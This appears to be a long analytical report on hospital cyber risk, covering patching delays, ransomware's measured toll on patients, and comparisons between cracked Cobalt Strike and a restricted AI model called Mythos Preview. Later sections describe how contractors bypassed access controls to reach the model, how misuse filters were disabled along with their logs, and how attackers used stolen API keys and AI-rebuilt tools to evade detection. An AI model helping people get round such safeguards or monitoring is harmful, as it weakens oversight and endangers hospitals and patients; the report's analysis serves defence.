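Hospitals are slower than most industries to fix security flaws. Cobalt, a security-testing company unrelated to the Cobalt Strike tool, compared 13 industries in 2025. SecurityBrief Asia reports that healthcare organisations took a median of 58 days to resolve the serious flaws that testers found, and resolved only 57.4% of them. Cobalt's *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* gives a half-life of 244 days for such flaws, compared with 43 in transportation. The half-life is presumably so much longer than the median because it also counts unfixed flaws.

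More encouragingly, the same release reports that nearly 40% of healthcare's agreed deadlines for fixing serious flaws in business-critical systems are three days, and that most organisations fix their most critical problems on time. A hospital may therefore patch its main records system quickly but leave a flaw in a storeroom computer for most of a year. Those priorities are sensible, but an attacker who gets into the storeroom computer may be able to reach other systems from it.

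More recent figures look much worse. In July 2026, Fortified Health Security, which sells security services to hospitals, reported that healthcare organisations had addressed 6.4% of their identified risks, down from 23.3% a year earlier (Healthcare Innovation, *Healthcare Organizations Find More Cyber Risks Than They Can Fix*, 2026). The average organisation also had 60% more risks rated critical or high.

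These "risks" include weak contracts and badly managed accounts as well as missing patches. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Fortified's assessors found a sixfold rise in supplier risks and a fourfold rise in identity and access problems. If the total had grown about 3.6 times, the percentage fixed would have fallen this far even if hospitals had fixed as many as before. So the figures are good evidence that hospitals are falling behind, but the reason may be the growing number of risks rather than slower work.

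### Why hospitals are slow

Hospitals treat patients around the clock, so they can't close for maintenance. Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida told Becker's Hospital Review that this is why records systems and other third-party clinical software go longer between upgrades. Many health systems also run on thin or negative margins and struggle to pay for advanced security tools. Those that can afford the tools still buy them slowly, because they need a special contract with any supplier that will handle patient data.

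Medical equipment is even harder to patch. Sher Baig of the security company Cyber Salus told a London conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* that infusion pumps, scanners and laboratory systems stay in use for 15 to 20 years on legacy operating systems. This equipment can still be in use long after the makers of those operating systems have stopped issuing patches. Rob Demain of e2e-assure, another security company, said most healthcare organisations can't see what is happening on large parts of their networks.

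A hospital also cannot write its own patch for a scanner and often has to wait for the manufacturer. The security company Forescout studied how ready hospitals were for encryption that resists quantum attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks*. It found that updates to medical devices could depend on the vendor's release schedule, recertification or hardware replacement. Security patches are simpler than new encryption but probably face much the same obstacles. Forescout also found more than 5,500 medical information systems exposed to the internet, mostly patient record systems and image archives.

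About 8% of more than 1.5 million patient-connected devices have vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, according to HIT Consultant. That is roughly 120,000 devices. If the manufacturer will never issue a patch, *p* has no value and the exposure window never closes, so it hardly matters whether the exploit took 20 days or one. For such equipment, Fortified advises hospitals to "contain what you can't replace" by putting it behind strict firewalls and never running it on an account that controls the rest of the network, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

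### The strain on the vulnerability database

A hospital that can install only some of its patches needs to know which ones matter. Much of that information comes from the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When someone publishes a vulnerability, NIST's analysts add its severity and the product versions it affects. Security tools can then use the entry to check automatically whether a hospital owns an affected product. If the entry is incomplete, the hospital's staff have to work this out themselves or pay someone else to do it.

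Many entries have been incomplete since 2024. NIST let its contract for the analysts lapse that February and hasn't cleared the backlog since. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that the backlog grew from about 13,000 vulnerabilities in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. That is roughly 740 more each month, the 40-and-30 problem on a national scale. NIST had promised to clear the backlog by September 2024, which would have meant processing about 6,200 vulnerabilities a month, but it has never processed more than 5,000 in a month.

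The inspectors found no strategic plan for the database. They also found that 34% of the entries for vulnerabilities attackers were already using were not complete within one weekday, the standard the inspectors had set. When the inspectors scored the severity of vulnerabilities themselves, they agreed with one another only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts have months of training and double-check every score. Still, a hospital that patches strictly in order of severity should treat the scores as rough.

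The lapsed contract started the backlog, but AI is likely to make it harder to clear. The inspector general expected more than 60,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly ten times as many as a decade earlier.

On August 12, 2026, NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* asked for public comments on how to redesign the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It covered seven topics, including how to rank risks and share information, and argued for replacing periodic patching and manual repair with continuous, automated work. NIST is also building an AI tool, V-etalon, to help fill in the database's entries. Health-ISAC's *NIST Seeks Input on Revising the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) explained the request to health organisations the next day, and comments closed on October 13. With a better database, a hospital would learn sooner what to patch, but staff would still have to find a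 time when the ward can do without the system.

### New risks, or the old ones faster?

Scott Dresen, chief information security officer of the Michigan health system Corewell Health, told Becker's Hospital Review that models like Mythos Preview shorten the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it, and make sophisticated attacks easier to carry out. He does not think they create entirely new risks. Chris Newton-Smith, who runs the compliance software company IO, similarly told Infosecurity Magazine that AI amplifies weaknesses healthcare already has.

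The evidence up to late 2025 mostly supports them. Verizon found that attackers who used AI to develop malicious software mostly applied it to well-known techniques, and less than 2.5% of the cases involved a technique with almost no earlier examples. These attackers used weaker models than Mythos Preview, so the pattern may not last, but the exposure-window argument doesn't depend on a new kind of attack.

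Faster exploitation alone can still make an adequate defence inadequate. The hospital that patches on day 15 had no exposure when exploits took 20 days, but is exposed for two weeks when they take one day. In its August bulletin, Health-ISAC noted that AI can combine several less severe vulnerabilities into one attack, so a hospital that fixes only the flaws with the highest scores could leave a usable route open. A small rural hospital that a skilled attacker would never have spent weeks on may also become worth attacking if an attack takes little effort.

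Dresen takes the threat seriously. Corewell assumes that these abilities will become widely available, and it plans to prevent, withstand and recover from fast, automated attacks. Health-ISAC wanted hospitals to do much the same. The phrase "no new risks" would mislead only a hospital that took it to mean its existing patching schedule was good enough.

### How do healthcare breaches begin?

Exploiting vulnerabilities is the most common way into healthcare organisations, but it accounted for only 20% of the 1,438 confirmed healthcare breaches in Verizon's data. Phishing (deceptive messages) accounted for 14% and stolen or misused login details for 11%. Attackers' use of AI doesn't affect breaches caused by staff mistakes, such as sending records to the wrong person, which have been among the sector's main causes of breaches for more than a decade.

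These proportions limit the danger somewhat. If faster exploitation doubled the number of breaches that begin with a vulnerability and changed nothing else, the total would rise by 20%. For the total to double, those breaches would have to increase sixfold. This calculation treats all breaches as equally harmful, but an attack that shuts down a hospital does far more harm to patients than a misdirected letter.

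The 20% figure is uncertain. Kutscher reports that exploits began 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated across all industries in 2025. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* attributes only 7% of the security company's cases to exploits, and 43.9% to valid accounts that lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). The companies have different customers and may classify cases differently. Verizon's figures put healthcare somewhere in between. A hospital without multifactor authentication would probably gain more by introducing it than by patching a few days sooner.

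Attackers also use passwords after the initial break-in. Verizon found that attackers misused login details at some stage of 39% of breaches across all industries, three times the share that began that way. According to Fortified's figures in Cybersecurity Dive, 92% of healthcare network domains had an administrator account whose password had not changed in more than three years. An attacker who gets such a password may not need another exploit.

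Breaches through suppliers are harder to separate from the exploit problem, because some of them begin with an exploit. Outside companies played a part in 32% of the healthcare breaches, and Verizon attributes some of that share to a 2025 campaign against Oracle's E-Business Suite, a widely used package of business software. The campaign, largely the work of a criminal group called Cl0p, exploited a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no patch existed. If AI makes zero-days easier to find, the supplier share could grow along with the exploit share, and a hospital can't install patches on its suppliers' machines.

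## What happens to patients when hospital systems fail?

Cyberattacks on hospitals have very probably killed people already. The best study found that patients who were in an American hospital when ransomware struck were about a third more likely to die there than they would otherwise have been. This supports the warning by Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC, in Digital Health Insights' *What could Claude Mythos mean for healthcare cyber risks?* (2026), that "if there's a persistent long-term outage, people could die". There is less evidence for his other fear, that hospitals across a whole region could lose their systems at the same time, because this has rarely happened.

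The statistical studies cover attacks between 2014 and 2021, before AI models could write working exploits. They show how much harm an outage does, but not whether Mythos-class models will cause more outages.

### From the laboratory to the bedside

When ransomware locks a laboratory results system, the laboratory can often still analyse blood, but staff have to deliver the results on paper. They copy out the patient's name and number by hand and carry the sheet to the ward, which takes time and allows mistakes. A doctor who suspects a heart attack needs a troponin result, which shows whether the heart muscle is damaged. One hospital worker described getting this result four hours late.

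*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 case studies from 13 countries and searched health forums on Reddit. Without electronic records, staff who missed an allergy when a patient arrived were unlikely to discover it later. Spinal surgeons who couldn't open scans risked operating at the wrong level of the spine. Some cancer teams reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory, and others lost the record of how much radiation a patient had already received. Junior doctors who had trained entirely on computers found the switch to paper especially hard.

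Straw and colleagues identify two groups at particular risk: people who need treatment within minutes or hours, such as those with a stroke or major injury, and people who depend on digital systems for routine treatment and can deteriorate quickly without it. For example, someone with diabetes may lose access to a glucose sensor at home, become seriously ill and arrive at a hospital that is using paper records because its systems are down.

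The review collected 316 accounts of harm, but they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of harm is. More than half came from Reddit posts, which clinicians checked for relevance without being able to confirm the events. Harm is probably also under-reported, because hospitals usually record safety incidents on the same computers that an attack disables.

### Guadeloupe, November 2026

The University Hospital of Guadeloupe, the largest hospital on a French Caribbean island of about 380,000 people, lost its computers and telephones on the evening of November 21, 2026. Staff thought the outage was a technical fault until they found encrypted databases, according to Journal du Net's *Le CHU de la Guadeloupe déclenche le plan blanc après une cyberattaque*. The next morning, the hospital activated its emergency plan, and couriers began carrying messages between departments.

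By the following Tuesday, staff still could not open electronic patient records and were processing prescriptions and collecting laboratory results by hand, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*. The hospital suspended radiotherapy for safety reasons, cancelled Monday's chemotherapy sessions, and postponed some operations, consultations and scans until at least the end of the week. Emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures continued. The attack did not affect the ambulance service, but the hospital asked people to come to its emergency departments only if they needed immediate care.

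These choices protected the patients in most immediate danger but delayed care for those with less urgent needs, including cancer patients, who can't always wait safely. The early reports include no count of patients harmed, and it may take months to learn whether the delays made anyone's cancer worse.

France's cybersecurity agency said the attack appeared to involve ransomware, and it was examining whether the intruders had come in through an IT supplier reportedly hacked months earlier. Nothing in the early accounts suggests that AI played a part. The hospital was moving to a new building, and its director said the disruption was easier to manage there because the computer systems were much harder to break into. Clubic's *Une cyberattaque frappe le CHU de Guadeloupe en plein déménagement* reports that the older Chauvel site suffered most.

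### Do more patients die?

Comparing raw death counts from before and during an attack would be misleading. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, so more of them die even if the computers keep working.

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, dealt with this by using comparison hospitals. They linked a database of ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 to claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. At each attacked hospital, they compared the death rate of patients who were there when the attack began with that of patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks. They then made the same comparison, for the same dates, at hospitals that had not suffered an attack:

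effect of the attack = gap at attacked hospitals − gap at comparison hospitals

At the comparison hospitals, the gap was 2.8 percentage points before adjustment for how ill the patients were. A study of attacked hospitals alone would have attributed all of that to ransomware. The comparison hospitals were in the same state but a different hospital region, so they were unlikely to be receiving patients the attacked hospital had turned away.

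After adjusting for age, illness and treatment, Neprash and colleagues found that the attack raised the death rate in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, against an average of about 3.7%. That is a 34% increase, or roughly one extra death for every 80 patients who were in hospital when the attack began. The standard error implies a plausible range of about 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points.

Attacked hospitals might differ from the others in ways that affect deaths. They were larger on average, and their death rate was already slightly higher in 2019. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, comparing attacked hospitals with ones that were attacked at least five weeks later, and found a 38% increase. They also found no hospital characteristic that predicted when an attack would come, which makes it unlikely that the attacks coincided with periods when more patients were dying anyway.

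The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the main estimate only slightly, to 1.15 percentage points, but widens the range until it just includes zero. An earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, used a broader set of comparison hospitals and put the increase at 21%. It also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. This may be because some of the patients who died were already close to death, or would have died elsewhere if the attack had not delayed their transfer. The 30-day measure may also have been too noisy to show the effect.

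However, the draft found that mortality rose more in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. This is what we would expect if disruption kills patients.

Neprash and colleagues estimated that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month, according to Straw and colleagues. The figure leaves out younger patients and older people with private Medicare plans, so the full toll was probably higher. The estimated deaths occurred without the very long outage that Weiss had in mind, since patient numbers at the attacked hospitals returned to normal within three weeks. But The National cites a count by the US Health Management Academy of more than 65 attacks that disrupted care between January 2022 and September 2026, five of which caused outages of over a month.

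### What happens at the hospitals nearby?

The number of patients at attacked hospitals fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack, according to the study's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the study's draft, ambulance arrivals at the attacked hospitals' emergency departments fell by 26%, and nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients.

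The most detailed account of what this does to a neighbour comes from San Diego. On May 1, 2021, ransomware hit Scripps Health, whose four hospitals handled about a quarter of the county's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments at a neighbouring organisation whose own computers were working normally. They compared three periods of four weeks:

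| At the two neighbouring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space, minutes | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The number of patients who gave up and left more than doubled. But patients with suspected strokes did not wait longer for a brain scan, so staff apparently protected the most urgent cases.

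This study is weaker than the one on deaths because it has no comparison hospitals. Anything else that changed in San Diego in May 2021 would also affect its figures. Visits stayed well above their earlier level after Scripps recovered, which suggests some of the increase had another cause, perhaps the season or people returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. The jump in ambulance arrivals is easier to attribute to the attack because most of it later disappeared.

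*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examined cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals. In the month before the attack, 4 of 10 people whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital survived with good brain function. Only 1 of 22 did during the attack, and 5 of 12 did afterwards. The fall is alarming, but the numbers are so small that three more survivors during the attack would have raised the rate from under 5% to 18%. The researchers also lacked complete data on ambulance journey times and bystander resuscitation, either of which could have affected survival more than hospital crowding did.

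Neprash and colleagues' national analysis found no increase in deaths among patients already at neighbouring hospitals. The estimated change for all hospitals in the same region was 0.13 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for the nearest neighbours alone is too imprecise to rule out a rise of almost one percentage point. The two findings can both be right, because the national analysis would miss someone whose heart stops at home and who dies in an emergency department without ever becoming a ward patient.

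A separate study of attacks in California from 2014 to 2020 also found that emergency visits fell at the targeted hospitals and rose at nearby ones. Drug Topics' *The Effect of Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals and Adjacent Health Systems* reports that the attacked hospitals took eight weeks to return to normal, compared with three weeks in the national study.

### When a supplier fails

An attack on a supplier can disrupt hospitals that are far apart. The best-known American case is the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that passes insurance claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It had effects across the industry. The attackers got in through a system without multifactor authentication, according to Digital Health Insights, so they did not need a new software flaw.

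During a cyberattack, a pharmacy may have a drug in stock but be unable to confirm that the patient's insurance will pay for it. Straw and colleagues collected accounts from various cyberattacks in which some patients faced much higher prices because discount coupons had stopped working, and some people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, could not get their prescriptions covered. In other accounts, patients with migraine or chronic pain went without their usual medicine. A study of hospital deaths would not include these harms.

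Harm is easier to count in the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company that serves hospitals in London and does much the same kind of work as Quest. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm, from cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death. These reports link the attack to individual cases, unlike the American estimate of extra deaths.

### Could a whole region lose its hospitals at once?

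In remarks Health-ISAC reproduced, Weiss expected AI tools to bring "less warning before attacks and a greater chance of simultaneous, multi hospital disruptions". Simultaneous outages would be worse than the same number at different times because patients would have fewer places to go for care.

Suppose a region has ten equally busy hospitals, and each hospital that is attacked has to turn away a fifth of its patients. If one is attacked, the other nine each receive about 2% more patients, which they can probably manage. If five are attacked, the other five each receive 20% more. If eight are attacked, the last two each receive 80% more, and some patients will presumably not get care in time. The American death estimates come mostly from attacks that left neighbouring hospitals working, so they may understate the effect of a regional outage.

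The closest precedent is WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world on May 12, 2017. In England, it infected 34 hospital trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals) and disrupted another 46. Microsoft had already released a patch, but none of the affected organisations had installed it, so a single flaw could disable many hospitals on the same day.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared infected and uninfected trusts, allowing for each trust's usual level of activity. Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients in the week of the attack and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. Five diverted ambulances. The study found no difference in emergency department deaths.

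That result is only mildly reassuring. A security researcher stopped the spread the same evening, so hospitals never faced the persistent outage that worries Weiss. The study also counted only deaths in emergency departments, about 310 across England that week. It left out deaths on the wards, where the American study found its increase. A later analysis, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found higher hospital mortality in 2017 at trusts more affected by WannaCry. But its mortality figure covered the whole year, and one bad week could hardly have changed it much. Trusts with neglected computers may have had other problems that affected patients.

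Ireland had a longer outage in 2021, when ransomware took down clinical systems across the national health service. One study in Straw and colleagues' review found that the share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before the attack to 3.1% afterwards. Such a small change could have other causes, but one would expect more pressure ulcers if nurses had less time to turn patients in bed.

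Hospital systems can also fail at the same time without an attack. The National reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 left hundreds of British hospitals and doctors' surgeries unable to confirm appointments or see patient information. Hospitals in Canada, Australia and the United Arab Emirates also had trouble. Microsoft blamed an internal technical and capacity problem. Most of the disruption was administrative, but it showed how many hospitals rely on the same company.

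In some places, losing even one hospital disrupts care across a whole region. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that attacked rural hospitals in the United States were four to seven times as far from the nearest unattacked hospital as attacked urban ones were. San Diego sent ambulances to other hospitals a few minutes away, but in much of the countryside there would have been no hospital close enough to do the same.

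## Is the abuse of earlier security-testing tools a fair comparison?

Health-ISAC and Quest compared Mythos Preview with Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, two security-testing products that criminals adopted. The comparison is fair as a warning that vetting customers does not keep a powerful tool away from criminals, but it is less reliable as a guide to what happens next. Criminals could copy Cobalt Strike and use it for years, whereas outsiders who get into Mythos Preview can use it only until Anthropic shuts them out. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is much more like the older products.

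### What the two products are for

Hospitals can pay specialists to pose as intruders and test whether security staff notice them. Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel are commercial products for these exercises. Raphael Mudge created Cobalt Strike in 2012, and it was one of the first widely available products of its kind, according to *Cobalt Strike as a Threat to Healthcare*, a 2021 briefing from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Health-ISAC describes Brute Ratel as a similar product that testers use to streamline the exercises.

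A security exercise is useful only if it resembles a real attack, so a product that simulates attacks well will also be useful to real attackers. Strategic Cyber, the company that first sold Cobalt Strike, saw this danger. It vetted its customers and charged high prices, according to the security company Recorded Future.

### How criminals got hold of them

Strategic Cyber also offered a trial version that people could download immediately. Someone removed its restrictions, and unauthorised copies began to appear on dark web marketplaces. The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) says pirated copies have been criminals' "go-to" tool for getting into networks since the mid-2010s. Legal versions come with free training guides and videos, so a criminal with a copy needs little money or skill. Health-ISAC and Quest had much the same worry about Mythos Preview.

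TechTarget dates the abuse from 2012, the year the product came out. The NCA's later date fits better with Recorded Future's account that the product was controlled at first, but even by that date the controls had held for only a few years.

The harm to healthcare was serious. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the kinds of ransomware that criminals spread with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. The attacks delayed laboratory results, scans and chemotherapy. Microsoft counted attacks by those kinds of ransomware, so some may not have involved a cracked copy. Microsoft does say that criminals used cracked copies against Ireland's health service, which had the long outage of 2021.

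Brute Ratel has a shorter record of abuse. The ransomware group BlackCat, whose affiliates claimed the attack on Change Healthcare, used it to spread ransomware inside victims' networks. BlackCat disbanded in March 2024, but Health-ISAC kept seeing Brute Ratel in attacks on healthcare organisations. Throughout 2024, Health-ISAC sent its members indicators, technical traces that show the tool is present.

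American health officials had warned about both products well before Mythos Preview. In October 2022, the health department's cybersecurity centre listed them among legitimate tools that attackers can turn against hospitals, as the blogger Dissent reported in *HC3* (2022). The list also included PowerShell and AnyDesk, ordinary programs for managing computers. A hospital can't ban everything on the list, because its own staff rely on some of it.

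### The 2023 court order

On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Health-ISAC and Fortra to disrupt the servers and internet addresses that criminals were using with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool. Microsoft said criminals had tried to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with cracked copies in the previous two years.

Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC told Pallardy, in *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals*, that the order let Microsoft take ownership of the internet addresses through which criminals controlled infected computers. The three organisations could also notify internet providers and national emergency response teams, which would help take the servers offline. A hospital computer might stay infected, but the criminals could no longer send it instructions.

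The case included copyright claims because the criminals had altered code belonging to Microsoft and Fortra. The claims were useful because Microsoft did not know exactly who the criminals were but could still act against their servers. The servers were around the world, including in China, Russia and the United States.

Health-ISAC joined the legal action and contributed data to the investigation. When it cited Cobalt Strike three years later, it knew from direct experience how hard it is to regain control of a tool. That experience makes the comparison better informed, but it may also have made Health-ISAC quick to see the same problem in a rather different technology.

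### Did the action work?

The number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in circulation fell by 80% over the next two years, according to Fortra (2025). The partners seized more than 200 internet domains that criminals were using. The average time between detecting an unauthorised copy and taking it down fell to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

In July 2024, police targeted the same copies in Operation Morpheus, led by the NCA. The operation identified 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, the providers had taken down 593 of the instances, or 86%.

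These are good results against one product, though Fortra has an interest in showing that criminals no longer favour its software. The 80% figure also covers only copies that somebody observed. Some criminals may have hidden their copies better, and others may have moved to a different tool.

There is much less sign that hospitals became safer. Health-ISAC counted 458 ransomware attacks in 2024, the second year of the campaign. In May of that year, ransomware disrupted care at Ascension, a network with 140 hospitals in 19 states. There might have been more attacks without the court order, but Fortra's figures can't show whether that is true. Microsoft had expected the criminals to try to revive their operations, and Weiss had thought that anything that would "slow them down" was worthwhile.

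### Hosted and downloadable tools

Fortra needed help from a court, the police and internet providers in many countries because cracked copies of Cobalt Strike run on computers that Fortra doesn't control. Mythos Preview is a hosted model, which means it runs on servers under Anthropic's control. Anthropic can examine users' requests and cancel their access. The maker of an open-weight model has no such control, because people download the model itself.

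| | Cracked Cobalt Strike | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it run? | On criminals' own or rented servers | On servers under Anthropic's control | On any sufficiently powerful computer |
| Can the maker see what users do? | No | Yes, where monitoring is switched on | No |
| Can the maker stop a user? | Only with outside help | Yes, by cancelling access | No |
| Can an outsider keep a copy? | Yes | Only by stealing the model's files | Yes, with the maker's permission |

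On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Anthropic disabled commercial access to Mythos and its public variant, Fable 5, within hours, though some American partners in Project Glasswing kept the preview version. By contrast, Cobalt Strike had been on sale for eleven years when its owner obtained the 2023 court order.

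The shutdown also cut off people who were using the models for defence, and they still had no access ten days later. A shutdown would not have affected criminals using a pirated program.

Anthropic's record of catching misuse is encouraging but incomplete. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and that was a case of illicit distillation (training another model on its output). But suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole a victim's API key, a kind of password that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations with Anthropic's less capable models. Attackers with a stolen key for Mythos Preview could do more damage in the same time.

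Monitoring can also conflict with customers' privacy, which matters to a hospital with patient records. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that automatically checks for misuse without retaining their data. Such a system might stop an attack in progress but leave investigators less to examine afterwards.

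### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen.

One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's account. The group worked out where to find the model partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published. David Lindner, a security executive outside Anthropic, told Fortune he wasn't surprised that the model had leaked so quickly.

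Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor. It had found no sign of a breach in its own systems or elsewhere beyond the vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

Anthropic's risk report of August 14 gave a fuller explanation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A few contractors at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights, the files needed to run it elsewhere, or reached customer data or Anthropic's core networks.

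The Next Web's account does not mention the forum group, but it very probably describes the same incident, because the month, the contractors and the two weeks all match. The outside tip may even have been Bloomberg's request for comment. It is harder to establish whether the group really attacked nobody, because that claim comes from Bloomberg's reporting on the group rather than from Anthropic's findings.

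Anthropic took 90 minutes to stop the intruders after learning about them, compared with an average of up to two weeks for a detected copy of Cobalt Strike. But it didn't find them itself. Although Anthropic could monitor its most dangerous model, it apparently didn't notice them using it for two weeks.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the same contractor platforms also ran without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, and the setting that disabled the filters also disabled their logs. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. The filters were unrelated to hacking, but the failure shows that a company can host a model without keeping a useful record of what people do with it. Anthropic concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

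Strategic Cyber and Anthropic made a similar mistake. Each vetted the customers it was worried about but left an easier route open, Strategic Cyber through a trial download and Anthropic through contractors. The wider access that Health-ISAC feared came in June, when Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Adding organisations does add staff and keys that someone could exploit, but a short list of partners had not kept out the April intruders, who came in through a supplier.

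### Finding the way in

Microsoft calls Cobalt Strike a "post-exploitation" tool, meaning that people use it after a break-in. A criminal with a cracked copy still needed a deceptive email, a stolen password or an exploit to get into a hospital. The comparison with Cobalt Strike understates the danger in one respect, because Mythos Preview can supply the exploit as well as help after the break-in.

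Attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. One reason is probably that exploits take skilled people a long time to write, so a model that writes them quickly could raise that share.

Mythos Preview's ability to help after a break-in, which it shares with Cobalt Strike, could matter in more attacks on hospitals than its new ability to write exploits. Only about a fifth of the healthcare breaches in Verizon's data began with a vulnerability, while help after the break-in is useful to an attacker who got in by any route, including a stolen password.

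Defenders would also find AI-written attack tools harder to recognise. Many criminals used the same program, Cobalt Strike, so security companies could learn to identify its servers and Health-ISAC could send every member the same list of indicators. But a model can write different code for each attack. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude models, though not Mythos-class ones, to rebuild its tools automatically whenever a security product detected them. Lists of indicators, one of Health-ISAC's main services, would quickly go out of date against such a group.

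The comparison also leaves out much of what the model can do for defenders. An exercise with Cobalt Strike shows one hospital its own weaknesses. If Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a laboratory results system and the system's maker repairs it, every hospital that installs the patch benefits. IBTimes UK reports that the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities between April and late May. Keeping it from honest users therefore gives up a shared benefit that Cobalt Strike did not offer.

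### If the model were open-weight

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals can keep using it even if the developer regrets the decision. They can also remove safeguards, much as someone removed the restrictions on the Cobalt Strike trial. A very capable model may need hardware that is too expensive for some people who could run a pirated program, but a ransomware group with money could rent it.

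The 2023 court order against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike would work poorly against open-weight models. The copyright claims behind it depended on criminals having no right to the software, but developers who release open-weight models usually let people copy them. The order was also effective because the cracked copies communicated with infected computers through servers that internet providers could block. Criminals could use an open-weight model to write exploits on a computer with no internet connection. Providers could still block the servers used in any resulting attack, but the criminals would keep the model and could try again.

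Just Security concludes that restricting Mythos Preview "only buys time", and that safeguards would have to cover every model with similar abilities, including Chinese open-source ones. The history of Cobalt Strike supports that conclusion. The two cases differ in one important way, because Anthropic can withdraw its model and Fortra could not withdraw the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. But withdrawing Mythos Preview would not protect a hospital from an equally capable model that another developer had already given away.

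## Did similar AI models spread as fast as predicted?

Similar models arrived a little sooner than Health-ISAC and Quest predicted, but from fewer companies. By the end of August 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that built working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview when Anthropic compared the two. Health-ISAC and Quest had expected Chinese firms to need until at least November. But there is good evidence of catching up for only one Chinese company, and several of its rivals have since deliberately made their models worse at cyberattacks.

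### What would count as a match?

Health-ISAC expected Chinese firms to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which is mid-November 2026 to mid-May 2027 if counted from the report. It also expected unregulated models for discovering vulnerabilities to spread across the internet by mid-to-late 2026, a period that is nearly over.

An AI developer that builds a model as capable as Mythos Preview can keep it private, sell the public a version that blocks dangerous requests, or publish the weights. Hospitals face the greatest risk from published weights, which the developer can't take back.

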